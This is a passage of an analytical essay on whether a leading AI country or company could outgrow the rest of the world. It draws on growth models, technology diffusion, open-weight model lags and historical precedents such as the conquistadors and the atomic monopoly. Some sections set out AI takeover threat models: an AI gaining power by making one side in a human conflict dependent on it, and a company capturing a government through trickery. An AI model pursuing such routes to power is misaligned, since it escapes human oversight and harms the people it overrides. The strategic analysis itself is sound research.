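A leading country might gain decisive power without attacking anyone. If its economy kept growing faster than all the others, it would eventually own nearly everything that produces wealth or weapons, and other countries would be too small to resist it. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, examines this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it tried hard to stop them from copying its technology. He doesn't address whether other countries would go to war before that happened.

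### Why a lead could widen

If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both grow at 3% a year, it will still be eight times as large a century later. Davidson's argument depends on superexponential growth, in which the percentage rate keeps rising. This could happen if AI systems and robots did all human work, since output would then pay for more of them. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

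His equation for the size of an economy after t years is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its starting size and k measures how strongly size speeds up growth. The percentage growth rate at any moment is k × Y, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose two economies that do not trade with each other start at 60 and 40, with k = 1/6000 per year. The larger one begins by growing 1% a year and the smaller one about 0.7%.

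| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 80 | 300 | 86 | 78% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The smaller economy is always exactly 50 years behind. It reaches 60 in year 50 and 100 in year 90, whereas the larger one reached 100 in year 40. This constant delay matters more as growth speeds up. The larger economy becomes infinite in year 100, so the equation can only describe the period before growth runs into physical limits.

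In Davidson's more realistic version, a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of about 3%. If both economies accelerate until they double every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large as its rival. But if growth levels off at one doubling every ten years, the leader is only about 2.6 times as large. The argument therefore depends on growth becoming very fast before it stops accelerating.

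### Trade and missing parts

Countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other three quarters traded among themselves, the equation implies that they would grow faster than it would. With k = 1/7500, which again starts the larger side at 1% growth, the American share would fall from 25% to less than 5% in 90 years. Davidson concludes that a leader needs more than half of world output, either alone or with allies.

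He thinks a leader could outgrow everyone else. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's is currently 1 to 3. If AI multiplied that ratio by eight, roughly the factor by which Britain's share of world output grew between 1500 and 1900, it would become 8 to 3, and the United States would produce 73% of world output. The same calculation gives China two thirds. The comparison with Britain is loose, because Britain's rise took four centuries and left it with only about 8% of world output. An alliance would need to grow much less, since the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce slightly more than half.

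The threshold of one half assumes that everyone gets the new AI at the same time and so has the same k. In the equation, an economy becomes infinite after 1/(kY₀) years, so the side with the larger kY₀ eventually outgrows the other. A country with a quarter of world output could outgrow the rest if its k were more than three times theirs. The only country with very advanced AI might have such an advantage for a while, but if the others copied its technology, their k would rise to match.

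The leader would also depend on other countries. The equation treats output as one substance, but an economy needs chips, robots, solar panels and roads, and no country makes all the parts. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about lithography machines before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. A leader that had more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and if its economy was doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover. It could also withdraw gradually, which he thinks more likely, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate a deal that protected its lead.

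This answer works only if both sides lose about equally. Suppose the leader starts with 60 units of output and the others with 40. If the leader loses two thirds and the others lose one third, the leader has 20 left and the others have about 27. Companies that make irreplaceable parts would also have a strong position. ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or refuse to cooperate and wait a few months for another AI company to catch up. The leader could offer ASML's suppliers more money and try to build its own machines, but ASML's factories contain many years' worth of those suppliers' output.

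### Copying what the leader invents

Davidson is least sure how to answer the objection that know-how spreads from leaders to followers, known as technological diffusion. Followers can copy discoveries that a leader has to make itself. In the twentieth century, Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods by adopting technologies that already existed.

Rivals have copied leaders in AI too. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it showed a graph of how performance rose with the computing power used for each answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Customers can also train their own models on the answers of a model they pay to use, or take apart a chip or robot to learn how it works.

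To outgrow the rest of the world, a government would have to forbid many profitable sales. When an American company sells a robot to a Brazilian one, both gain, but other Brazilian companies may also learn how to build robots. That would reduce America's future share of world output, which the seller has no reason to care about. A ban would make the United States poorer in the short run. It would also shut friendly democracies out of trade in order to dominate them, which many Americans would oppose.

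Factories make secrecy harder still. AI systems are most valuable when they have workers, machines and raw materials to direct, and most of these are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling workers in existing German factories how to build robots. Those robots would build the next generation in Germany too, so the world's most advanced machines would be spread over many countries from the start. If several American companies competed for the work, the German factory owners might keep most of the profit.

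This does not guarantee Germany any power. An American company with a monopoly could charge so much for its AI that it took most of the profit, and use the money to buy the factories. It could also instruct its AI systems not to help German companies copy anything. Still, the German government could tax, inspect or seize the factories, which gives it more leverage than it would have over a data centre in Texas.

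Davidson concludes that a leader would need a large, well-coordinated campaign to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely come from an alliance of the United States and other democracies that wanted to leave authoritarian countries behind, and he sees current export controls on AI chips as an early step. China could lead a similar bloc. The other possibility is that a small group seizes control of a government and uses obedient AI systems to run the state and much of the economy, which would let it ban any sale it wanted. But this group would already have concentrated power at home before its country outgrew any others, so growth would only extend that power.

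Davidson's last objection is that a winning bloc would set a precedent. If 100 people each controlled 1% of the world economy, 51 of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who expected this might prefer a rule that nobody outgrows anybody.

Davidson doubts this would stop a determined bloc. People stage coups even though a successful coup makes the next one more likely. Members might trust one another because they share an ideology, or they might use AI to make binding promises. A single country would have the least to worry about, since its government could prevent half the economy from breaking away. An alliance has no government above its members, so I think the objection is stronger for alliances, particularly once the rival that united them has become harmless.

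### Space and the single company

A leader could also claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that collected most of the rest would have far more energy than everyone else combined. But it is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the solar system, especially if others anticipated this and raced to claim their own share.

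Even dividing the solar system in proportion to economic output could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country produced 90% of world output because its technology was far ahead. Technology would eventually approach physical limits, and other countries would catch up. But if the country had already claimed 90% of the solar system, it would keep that share after its technological lead ended.

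Davidson considers it less likely, though "strikingly plausible", that a single company could outgrow the world. It would first have to gain a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then need to get more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings, before another company caught up.

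Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. If a company acquired $1 trillion of it and had nine months left, its capital would have to double every month:

$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

Davidson at first thought such fast growth unlikely, because he expected capital to double only about once a year soon after AI matched people at all work. He later added that growth should be measured from the end of a software intelligence explosion, when the company's AI would be far more capable, and that this made the scenario more plausible.

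A company would have one advantage over a country, because its managers could refuse every sale that helped a rival. But a government would have strong reasons to intervene against a private company that was building the industrial base for an army. To continue, the company would need the government's support or would have to make the government too dependent on its services to risk interfering.

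### Secrecy when AI systems do the research

Technical knowledge has historically spread through people, who change jobs, publish papers, talk to friends and sometimes take bribes. If AI systems did all the research inside a data centre, few people would understand the important details, and a foreign intelligence service would have hardly anyone to recruit. It would probably also be easier for an AI company to control what its systems reveal than for an industry to control what tens of thousands of employees reveal.

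Copying might also become too slow to matter. Suppose the leader's technology advances a hundred times as fast as today, and a rival's engineers need six months to take apart a new robot and work out how to manufacture it. In those six months the leader makes fifty years of progress at today's rate, so the copy is long out of date. This assumes the rival's engineers don't have comparable AI. If AI speeds up invention a hundredfold, it should speed up copying too, since the engineers start with a finished product that they know works.

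Much therefore depends on how good the follower's AI is. In the accelerating example (r = 1.39), a three-month lag initially makes the leader's software about 1.6 times as good as the follower's. By the ninth doubling, the same lag makes it about 14 times as good. A follower that far behind might understand very little of what the leader was building.

The software explosion has to level off at some point, and then followers can reach a similar level. If factories still double only about once a year, a leader with a six-month head start won't complete even one extra doubling before its rivals have AI about as good as its own. A short software lead would let the leader outgrow the world only if physical production also became extremely fast before the lead ran out. Whether production would speed up in time seems more important than whether the leader can stop leaks, and nobody has good evidence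 about it.

Secrecy could fail more suddenly if someone stole a model. Automating research would leave fewer people who could leak the leader's secrets, but it would put most of those secrets in a single file. That file would hold the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that store the model's abilities. Amazon's model Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which would fit on a pocket-sized drive at one byte each. Anyone who stole the leader's best weights and had enough chips to run them would gain a copy of its whole research workforce, including the tacit knowledge that stolen blueprints leave out.

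A stolen model would start to go out of date at once, and the thief would need to run it on a very large number of chips to keep up. The leader could also use its own AI to guard its networks. But the thief's copies could continue the research from the point of the theft, so one successful theft might close most of the gap.

The leader could reduce another kind of leak by selling only weaker models and keeping the best for itself. Rivals could then learn only from the weaker ones. But the leader would give up revenue it needed for chips, and its customers might move to a competitor that sold a better model. A company with a secure monopoly could afford this much more easily than one in a close race.

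### How far behind the followers are

One way to measure diffusion in AI is to compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open model's score on an index of AI progress and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it.

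On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier lags, measured on the day each model's weights came out, were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. These lags show no steady trend.

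Other measures give similar or somewhat longer gaps. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January on its capability index. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

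The measured lag also depends on the test. The undated comparison *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers of open models may have trained on the public questions or on similar material, which would partly explain the shorter lag on public tests.

All these figures measure the gap from the date a closed model became available to the public. If a company had already used the model internally for three months, a follower that appears to be three months behind is really six months behind. Raschka also points out that the companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Moonshot also had its model before the public did, but it released the weights just twelve days after it began selling access. The gap between what the leading closed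 companies have and what anyone can download is therefore probably larger than three months, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

The leading companies are also close to one another. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on a different index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. On that evidence, no company's lead looked decisive.

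This is good evidence that AI know-how spreads quickly when companies compete for customers and release their best models or something close to them, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a leader tried to stop that spread. Such a leader would publish nothing, sell less and guard its model weights, and the gap might grow well beyond a few months. Open models also give followers only the software part of the loop. A country that can download Kimi still needs chips to run it and factories to build what it designs.

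### A discovery that one company held first

In November 2026 Anthropic had to decide what to do with a set of cryptographic discoveries. Public-key encryption, which lets two people communicate securely without first meeting to agree on a secret key, protects web browsing and private messages. It relies on mathematical problems that everyone believes are hard. Two months earlier, Pimpale (2026) had warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI mathematics might prove some of these beliefs wrong.

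Large quantum computers, which nobody has yet built, would break much of the encryption in use today, so governments and companies have begun moving to new systems, many of which use lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. You can easily pick a grid point and move a short distance away from it, but anyone else would find it very hard to work out where you started. The US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic patterns make the systems more efficient. Unstructured lattices are less efficient, but they lack these patterns, which an attacker might be able to exploit.

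Unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm that exploits the patterns. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives its running time, for a structured lattice with a fixed number of components of size n, as

n^O(log n)

which is called quasi-polynomial. To see why this matters, compare an attack that takes 2^n steps with one that takes n^(log₂ n) steps. If n rises from 1,024 to 2,048, the exponential attack becomes 2^1024 times as long, while the quasi-polynomial one becomes only about two million times as long. Making n larger therefore adds far less security than cryptographers had believed.

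The algorithm does not threaten the actual standards, which keep n at 256 and gain security by adding more components. Even against their smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks are much faster, but no one is close to being able to run even those. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and its other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices.

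The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Anthropic gave drafts of the papers to several members and to the US government on 16 November, then published the papers on 30 November. CIRG published its assessment the same day. It advised everyone to continue moving to post-quantum systems, to combine schemes based on different mathematics, and to design products so that a broken scheme can be replaced quickly. It also asked AI companies to share what they had tried and which systems had resisted attack, because outsiders learn from failed attacks too.

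If Anthropic had withheld the results, it could not have used them to read anyone's messages without an enormous quantum computer and a much better algorithm. Even a remarkable discovery would have given it little power without the physical steps of the loop. It would still have gained foresight, because it could have worked on the attack in private and avoided structured lattices while the rest of the world spent years adopting them. CIRG expects that researchers will soon improve the attack, although nobody knows whether it will ever become practical. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), so a breakthrough in ten years could still expose messages sent today.

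Withholding would matter much more for a weakness in encryption that people already use. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that their researchers had separately found such weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government and are consulting it on what to disclose and when. They have not published the details.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of one such discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use, but declined to name them. He saw no immediate threat to the public and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. So for a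 time, only a small number of people in two companies and a few government agencies had this knowledge about the world's communications.

There are good reasons to delay publishing a security weakness, because publication helps attackers until everyone has repaired it, and AI has shortened the time attackers need to exploit it. Epoch AI reported in October that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. But delay also leaves those who know about the weakness free to use it. An unscrupulous company could break into its rivals' networks and copy their models, which would extend a lead in mathematics to the rest of AI research.

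The leader could not count on much time before rivals caught up. Rumours about the cryptography findings circulated days before Anthropic published anything, and researchers who hear that an attack exists know where to look. OpenAI's models were finding weaknesses in the same period as Anthropic's. CIRG also mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices that run in somewhat less than exponential time and use a mathematical result from OpenAI. The two companies were so close that either could probably have kept a discovery to itself for months, but not for years.

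## How decisive were large technological leads in the past?

Whether a lead of months or years matters depends on how much power technology gives whoever is ahead. Three well-documented cases of a very large lead are the Spanish in the Americas in the early sixteenth century, Britain during the Industrial Revolution, and the United States from 1945 to 1949, when no other country had atomic bombs. The Spanish and the British gained control over many millions of people, while the United States gained surprisingly little from its monopoly. None of the three came to dominate the whole world.

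### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), written by Daniel Kokotajlo at the research group AI Impacts, uses three conquests to argue that an AI system with few resources would not need almost godlike technology to take over the world. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later his side captured Tenochtitlan, the capital of an empire of several million people. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers, ambushed the emperor at a meeting, and gave orders through him for months. Between 1506 and 1513 Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, captured ports that controlled much of the Indian Ocean's trade.

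The Europeans had better ships and armour than their enemies, and in the Americas only they had steel, horses and gunpowder. Kokotajlo thinks this lead was useful but modest. The Europeans' guns were slow to reload, their enemies did kill armoured men, and some of Albuquerque's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the Europeans also had more strategic and diplomatic skill because they had done this before. The Portuguese had been seizing African ports for about a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

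In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from the same year, Kokotajlo describes conquest as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A small force wins a fight, gains allies, and uses them to win a larger fight. By the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. An AI system could gain power in a similar way by advising one side in a human conflict until that side could not manage without it.

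### What the allies and smallpox contributed

Historians draw a different lesson from the same numbers. Carballo (2021), in *Native conquistadors*, argues that the Aztec empire could not have fallen without native allies, above all the people of Tlaxcala, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades. They provided tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the country, food, and a refuge after the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1520. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books on how such alliances formed, rather than on how a few Spaniards beat so many people. In one of them, Stefan Rinke treats the city's fall as the culmination of a larger Mesoamerican war.

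If so, it is less obvious why the Spanish, rather than the Tlaxcalans, ended up in charge. Carballo argues that the allies misjudged what Spain wanted. Mesoamerican empires taxed the cities they conquered but left their governments and religions alone, whereas Spain was starting to rule its colonies directly. Fear also played a part. In his letters, Cortés describes burning more than ten Tlaxcalan villages before Tlaxcala made peace. At least ten ships also brought men, horses and weapons to the Spanish between mid-1520 and early 1521, so their allies could see that more Spaniards would keep coming. Kokotajlo, by contrast, describes the Spanish as cut off from resupply.

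Disease also helped the Spanish. Smallpox reached the mainland in the spring of 1520 and Tenochtitlan that autumn. According to *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1995), it killed the Aztec ruler Cuitlahuac, who had driven the Spanish out, after only 80 days in power. New rulers normally raided the subject towns to secure their obedience, but Cuitlahuac's young successor had no time to do this, and Cortés won the towns over one by one. But smallpox also killed Tlaxcalans, including the leader who had done most to keep Tlaxcala on Cortés's side.

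Estimates of the death toll from this epidemic range from the level of a mild European outbreak to half the population, and McCaa favours a figure in between. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) gives 5 to 8 million deaths, and another 7 to 17 million in the epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576. More people may therefore have died after the empire fell than before, so disease probably does more to explain why Spanish rule lasted than why Cortés won.

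Kokotajlo correctly answers that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. But Albuquerque was trying to seize ports rather than conquer an empire, and he failed to take Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea route open to his rivals. Other expeditions failed completely. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four of them survived. The Mapuche of southern Chile learned to fight on horseback and stayed independent for about three centuries.

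The Spanish wanted to dominate, so their limits came from a lack of ability. At first they worked through local nobles and collected tribute much as the Aztecs had. In Peru the last Inca stronghold held out until 1572. The historian Matthew Restall, whose work Dyck reviews, argues that the conquest remained incomplete throughout the sixteenth century.

The historians' criticism does not refute Kokotajlo's main point that a party with a tiny share of the world's resources can gain control of much more by exploiting other people's quarrels. But the case provides little evidence about how large a technological lead has to be, because nobody can separate the effect of the technology from the effects of the allies, the epidemic and the reinforcements.

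### Britain's industrial lead

Britain's lead is much easier to measure. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives these percentages of world manufacturing output:

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
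| India and Pakistan | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

At its peak, Britain had about 2% of the world's people and produced more than a fifth of the world's manufactured goods. The economic historian Paul Bairoch also estimated industrial production per person, setting Britain in 1900 at 100. In his figures, which Macmillan reprints, Britain was at 64 in 1860, the United States at 21, France at 20 and Germany at 15. If output per person grew steadily between the dates he gives, Britain had passed the 1860 level of the United States in about 1817 and that of Germany in about 1792. By this measure, it was more than 40 years ahead of the United States and France, and almost 70 years ahead of Germany.

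This lead was overwhelming against China. In 1839 Chinese officials destroyed more than 1,000 tonnes of opium that British merchants were smuggling into the country. Britain sent a fleet that included the *Nemesis*, an iron steamship that could travel up shallow rivers and against the wind. Chinese war junks could not stop it. In the treaty of 1842, China gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars.

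Britain did not try to govern China. Its ministers wanted trade, and an occupation would have been very expensive. Britain probably could not have governed China anyway, because better ships did not reduce the number of soldiers an occupation would need. A common military rule of thumb is that holding a hostile country takes about 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants. China had about 400 million people, so Britain would have needed about 8 million soldiers at a time when Britain and Ireland together had only about 27 million people.

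Britain's lead gave it much less power over other industrial countries. France launched the first ocean-going armoured warship, *Gloire*, in 1859, a year before Britain launched *Warrior* in response. A country decades behind in industry as a whole could still be slightly ahead in warships by putting its best engineers and much of its money into a few of them.

Britain also failed to keep its technology to itself. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for America in disguise, having memorized the design of the machines. Within a few years he had a mill running in Rhode Island. By the 1840s Britain was less able to keep its secrets, and also less willing, because its machine makers wanted foreign customers. British investors later financed many American railways.

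In the early 1820s Britain mined about 15 times as much coal as Germany. By the early 1900s it mined only one and a half times as much, according to figures in Fordham University's Modern History Sourcebook. By 1913 Germany had a larger share of world industrial production than Britain, and the United States had overtaken Britain even in production per person. Britain therefore led its main rivals for about a century and used that time to acquire a huge empire, but it never came close to being able to defeat all the other powers together.

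### The atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. It was the only country with these weapons, which could destroy a city, until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. But declassified US government figures show that the United States had few of them during those four years.

| Year | American bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
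| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 |

Even these numbers overstate what the country could have done at short notice. The early bombs were stored in pieces, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. Only about 30 aircraft could carry them in 1948.

In the comments on Katja Grace's summary of Bostrom, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world if it had attacked Soviet cities with its first few atomic bombs and quickly built more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already lost much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941–1942 and recovered. This second reader thought that losing a few cities would only have given Stalin a reason to take the rest of Europe.

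A committee of American officers under the air force general Hubert Harmon reached a similar conclusion in May 1949, after assessing the existing plan for an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill about 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%. But it did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, or the attack to stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people, ten times as many, in the Second World War without surrendering. If it had surrendered to the United States, occupying a country of 170 million people would have required about 3.4 million troops, by the rule of thumb for occupations. In 1948 the entire American armed forces had fewer than 1.5 million.

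So for most of its atomic monopoly, the United States could not dominate the Soviet Union by force, and its leaders did not want to try. Some prominent people suggested using the monopoly while it lasted. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic America would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy.

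President Truman's government tried to negotiate instead. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented its plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world, from uranium mining onwards, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and objected to losing its veto, and the talks failed. As the Soviets saw it, the plan would have stopped their research at once while the Americans kept their bombs, and their knowledge of how to make them, for years.

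Unwillingness to attack mattered more later, when the United States had hundreds of bombs and the Soviet Union only a handful. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, publicly called for the country to consider starting a war to compel peace. The government disowned his speech. A few days later the air force suspended Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for talking openly about a preventive attack, and Truman told the country that he did not believe in preventive war.

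The nuclear monopoly seems to have given the United States little control over Soviet behaviour. Soviet troops remained in eastern Europe, communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin four months later. The bomb may have discouraged him from invading western Europe, but we cannot know whether he would have invaded without it.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Much of the remaining delay came from finding uranium and building reactors and processing plants. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was still predicting a Soviet bomb in mid-1953. A leader that does not know how far behind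 its rivals are may wait too long to use its lead, or attack unnecessarily.

### Thirty years of lead, or three

A year before he wrote about the conquistadors, Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, had drawn a more general lesson from the industrial era. He accepted Paul Christiano's expectation that AI progress would be gradual, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. His argument then had four steps:

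1. Several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 years and about 4 months should give the same advantage.
3. Leads of that length are common in technology.
4. A leading AI project could keep such a lead for a few years, because spying would not speed up as much as research, and rich backers could support a project that sold nothing.

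He concluded that even if progress was gradual, there was at least a 30% chance that one AI project would be able to take over the world.

The first step is hard to test. Kokotajlo's example is the Germany of 1939 attacking the world of 1910. Its aircraft and tanks would have had no equals, but the industries of 1910 could not have supplied enough fuel and spare parts for them. In 1860, Britain was more than 30 years ahead of its rivals in industrial output per person, yet it could not have conquered them. Kokotajlo meant a lead in military technology generally, so this does not refute him, but it suggests that such broad leads over other major powers are rare. An AI company 30 years ahead would also differ from a country 30 years ahead, because everything around the company, including its suppliers and its government's army, would still have ordinary technology.

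Kokotajlo himself found a worse problem, in the fourth step. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. The two are related by

lead in years = lead in ideas / ideas the follower gains per year

Suppose that a leader has 90 ideas that its rival lacks and the rival gains 30 a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the rival gains 300 ideas a year, and the same 90 ideas are a lead of less than four months. A 30-year lead at the old speed would have been 900 ideas, which is a three-year lead at the new speed. That is why Kokotajlo thought three years would be enough. But a company that was three years ahead before the acceleration has only 90 of those ideas, and it has to find the other 810 while its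 rivals are speeding up too.

Davidson compares the leader and follower to two identical cars on a motorway slip road. If both accelerate in the same way, the distance between them grows, but the second car remains three seconds behind. The same happens in his growth equation when two economies do not trade. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind blowing on both cars, the distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. The wind represents discoveries that everyone can use. In that case, keeping a three-year lead through an AI boom would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

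Kokotajlo accepted that this overturned his main argument and led to "something close to the opposite conclusion", that the more widely AI progress is spread, the less likely any one project is to gain a decisive lead. He still believed that a lead of a few months to three years would be enough during such a boom, and that leads of that size were common. He also thought a single company might succeed if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research when the boom began. He pointed out that a company would not need to defeat the US government in a war if it could gain control of it through lobbying, activism and trickery.

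The correction is convincing, so the outcome depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own unpublished work. That share was low in nineteenth-century industry, where engineers moved between firms and countries. It could become much higher if AI systems did most research inside a few companies that published little. No good estimate of the current share exists.

### The people each leader needed

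All three leaders depended on large numbers of people who could refuse to cooperate, and sometimes did. Tlaxcala kept some self-government for the rest of the sixteenth century while its soldiers fought in Spain's later wars, from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States. The British East India Company had five or six Indian soldiers for every British one. When much of its Bengal army rebelled in 1857, Britain needed more than a year to regain control, with help from other Indian troops.

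The United States had the same problem at the height of its power. In January 1946, thousands of American soldiers marched in Manila to demand that the army send them home. The armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947. Many scientists also left Los Alamos for universities after the war, which is one reason the country had so few bombs. Truman would have had to persuade many tired people to help him before he could use a larger share of the country's wealth to dominate the world.

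A party that fully controlled an automated loop would not have to persuade soldiers and scientists to stay, because robots and AI researchers would do their work, though these machines might have aims of their own. The three cases may therefore understate how much power a large lead could bring. Grace observed that even if the atomic bomb had enabled the United States to dominate the world, a small group within the country would have found it hard to do the same. The bomb project employed well over 100,000 people at its peak, and the bombs belonged to an elected government. If machines did that work, a small group could build such weapons and decide alone how to use them.

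## How could control of the loop become control over people and states?

A party that controlled the loop would have better technology than anyone else, but other people could still refuse to do what it wanted. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, gives the example of the wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but still failed to get the governments it wanted. To turn a technological lead into control over people, a party would have to overpower them, persuade them, or stop needing their cooperation.

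### Force against countries with nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons allow a weak country to resist a much stronger one. The political scientist James Fearon explains why in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Before 1945, a country's safety depended on the size of its forces, and so on its economy. Now a country with nuclear missiles can destroy an invader's cities even while losing on the battlefield. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but the United States can neither safely invade it nor make it give up its weapons.

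Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to wrestling, where the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its survival will usually accept more risk than one that wants to expand. So even a country whose economy had outgrown the rest of the world's could not simply give orders to Russia or China.

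This protection depends on a second-strike capability, meaning enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to make retaliation devastating. To remove it, an attacker would have to destroy the weapons before their owner could use them, shoot down the missiles in flight, or cut the links between the country's leaders and its forces.

Destroying the weapons means finding nearly all of them at once. Suppose a country keeps ten missile submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the probability of destroying all ten is

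0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

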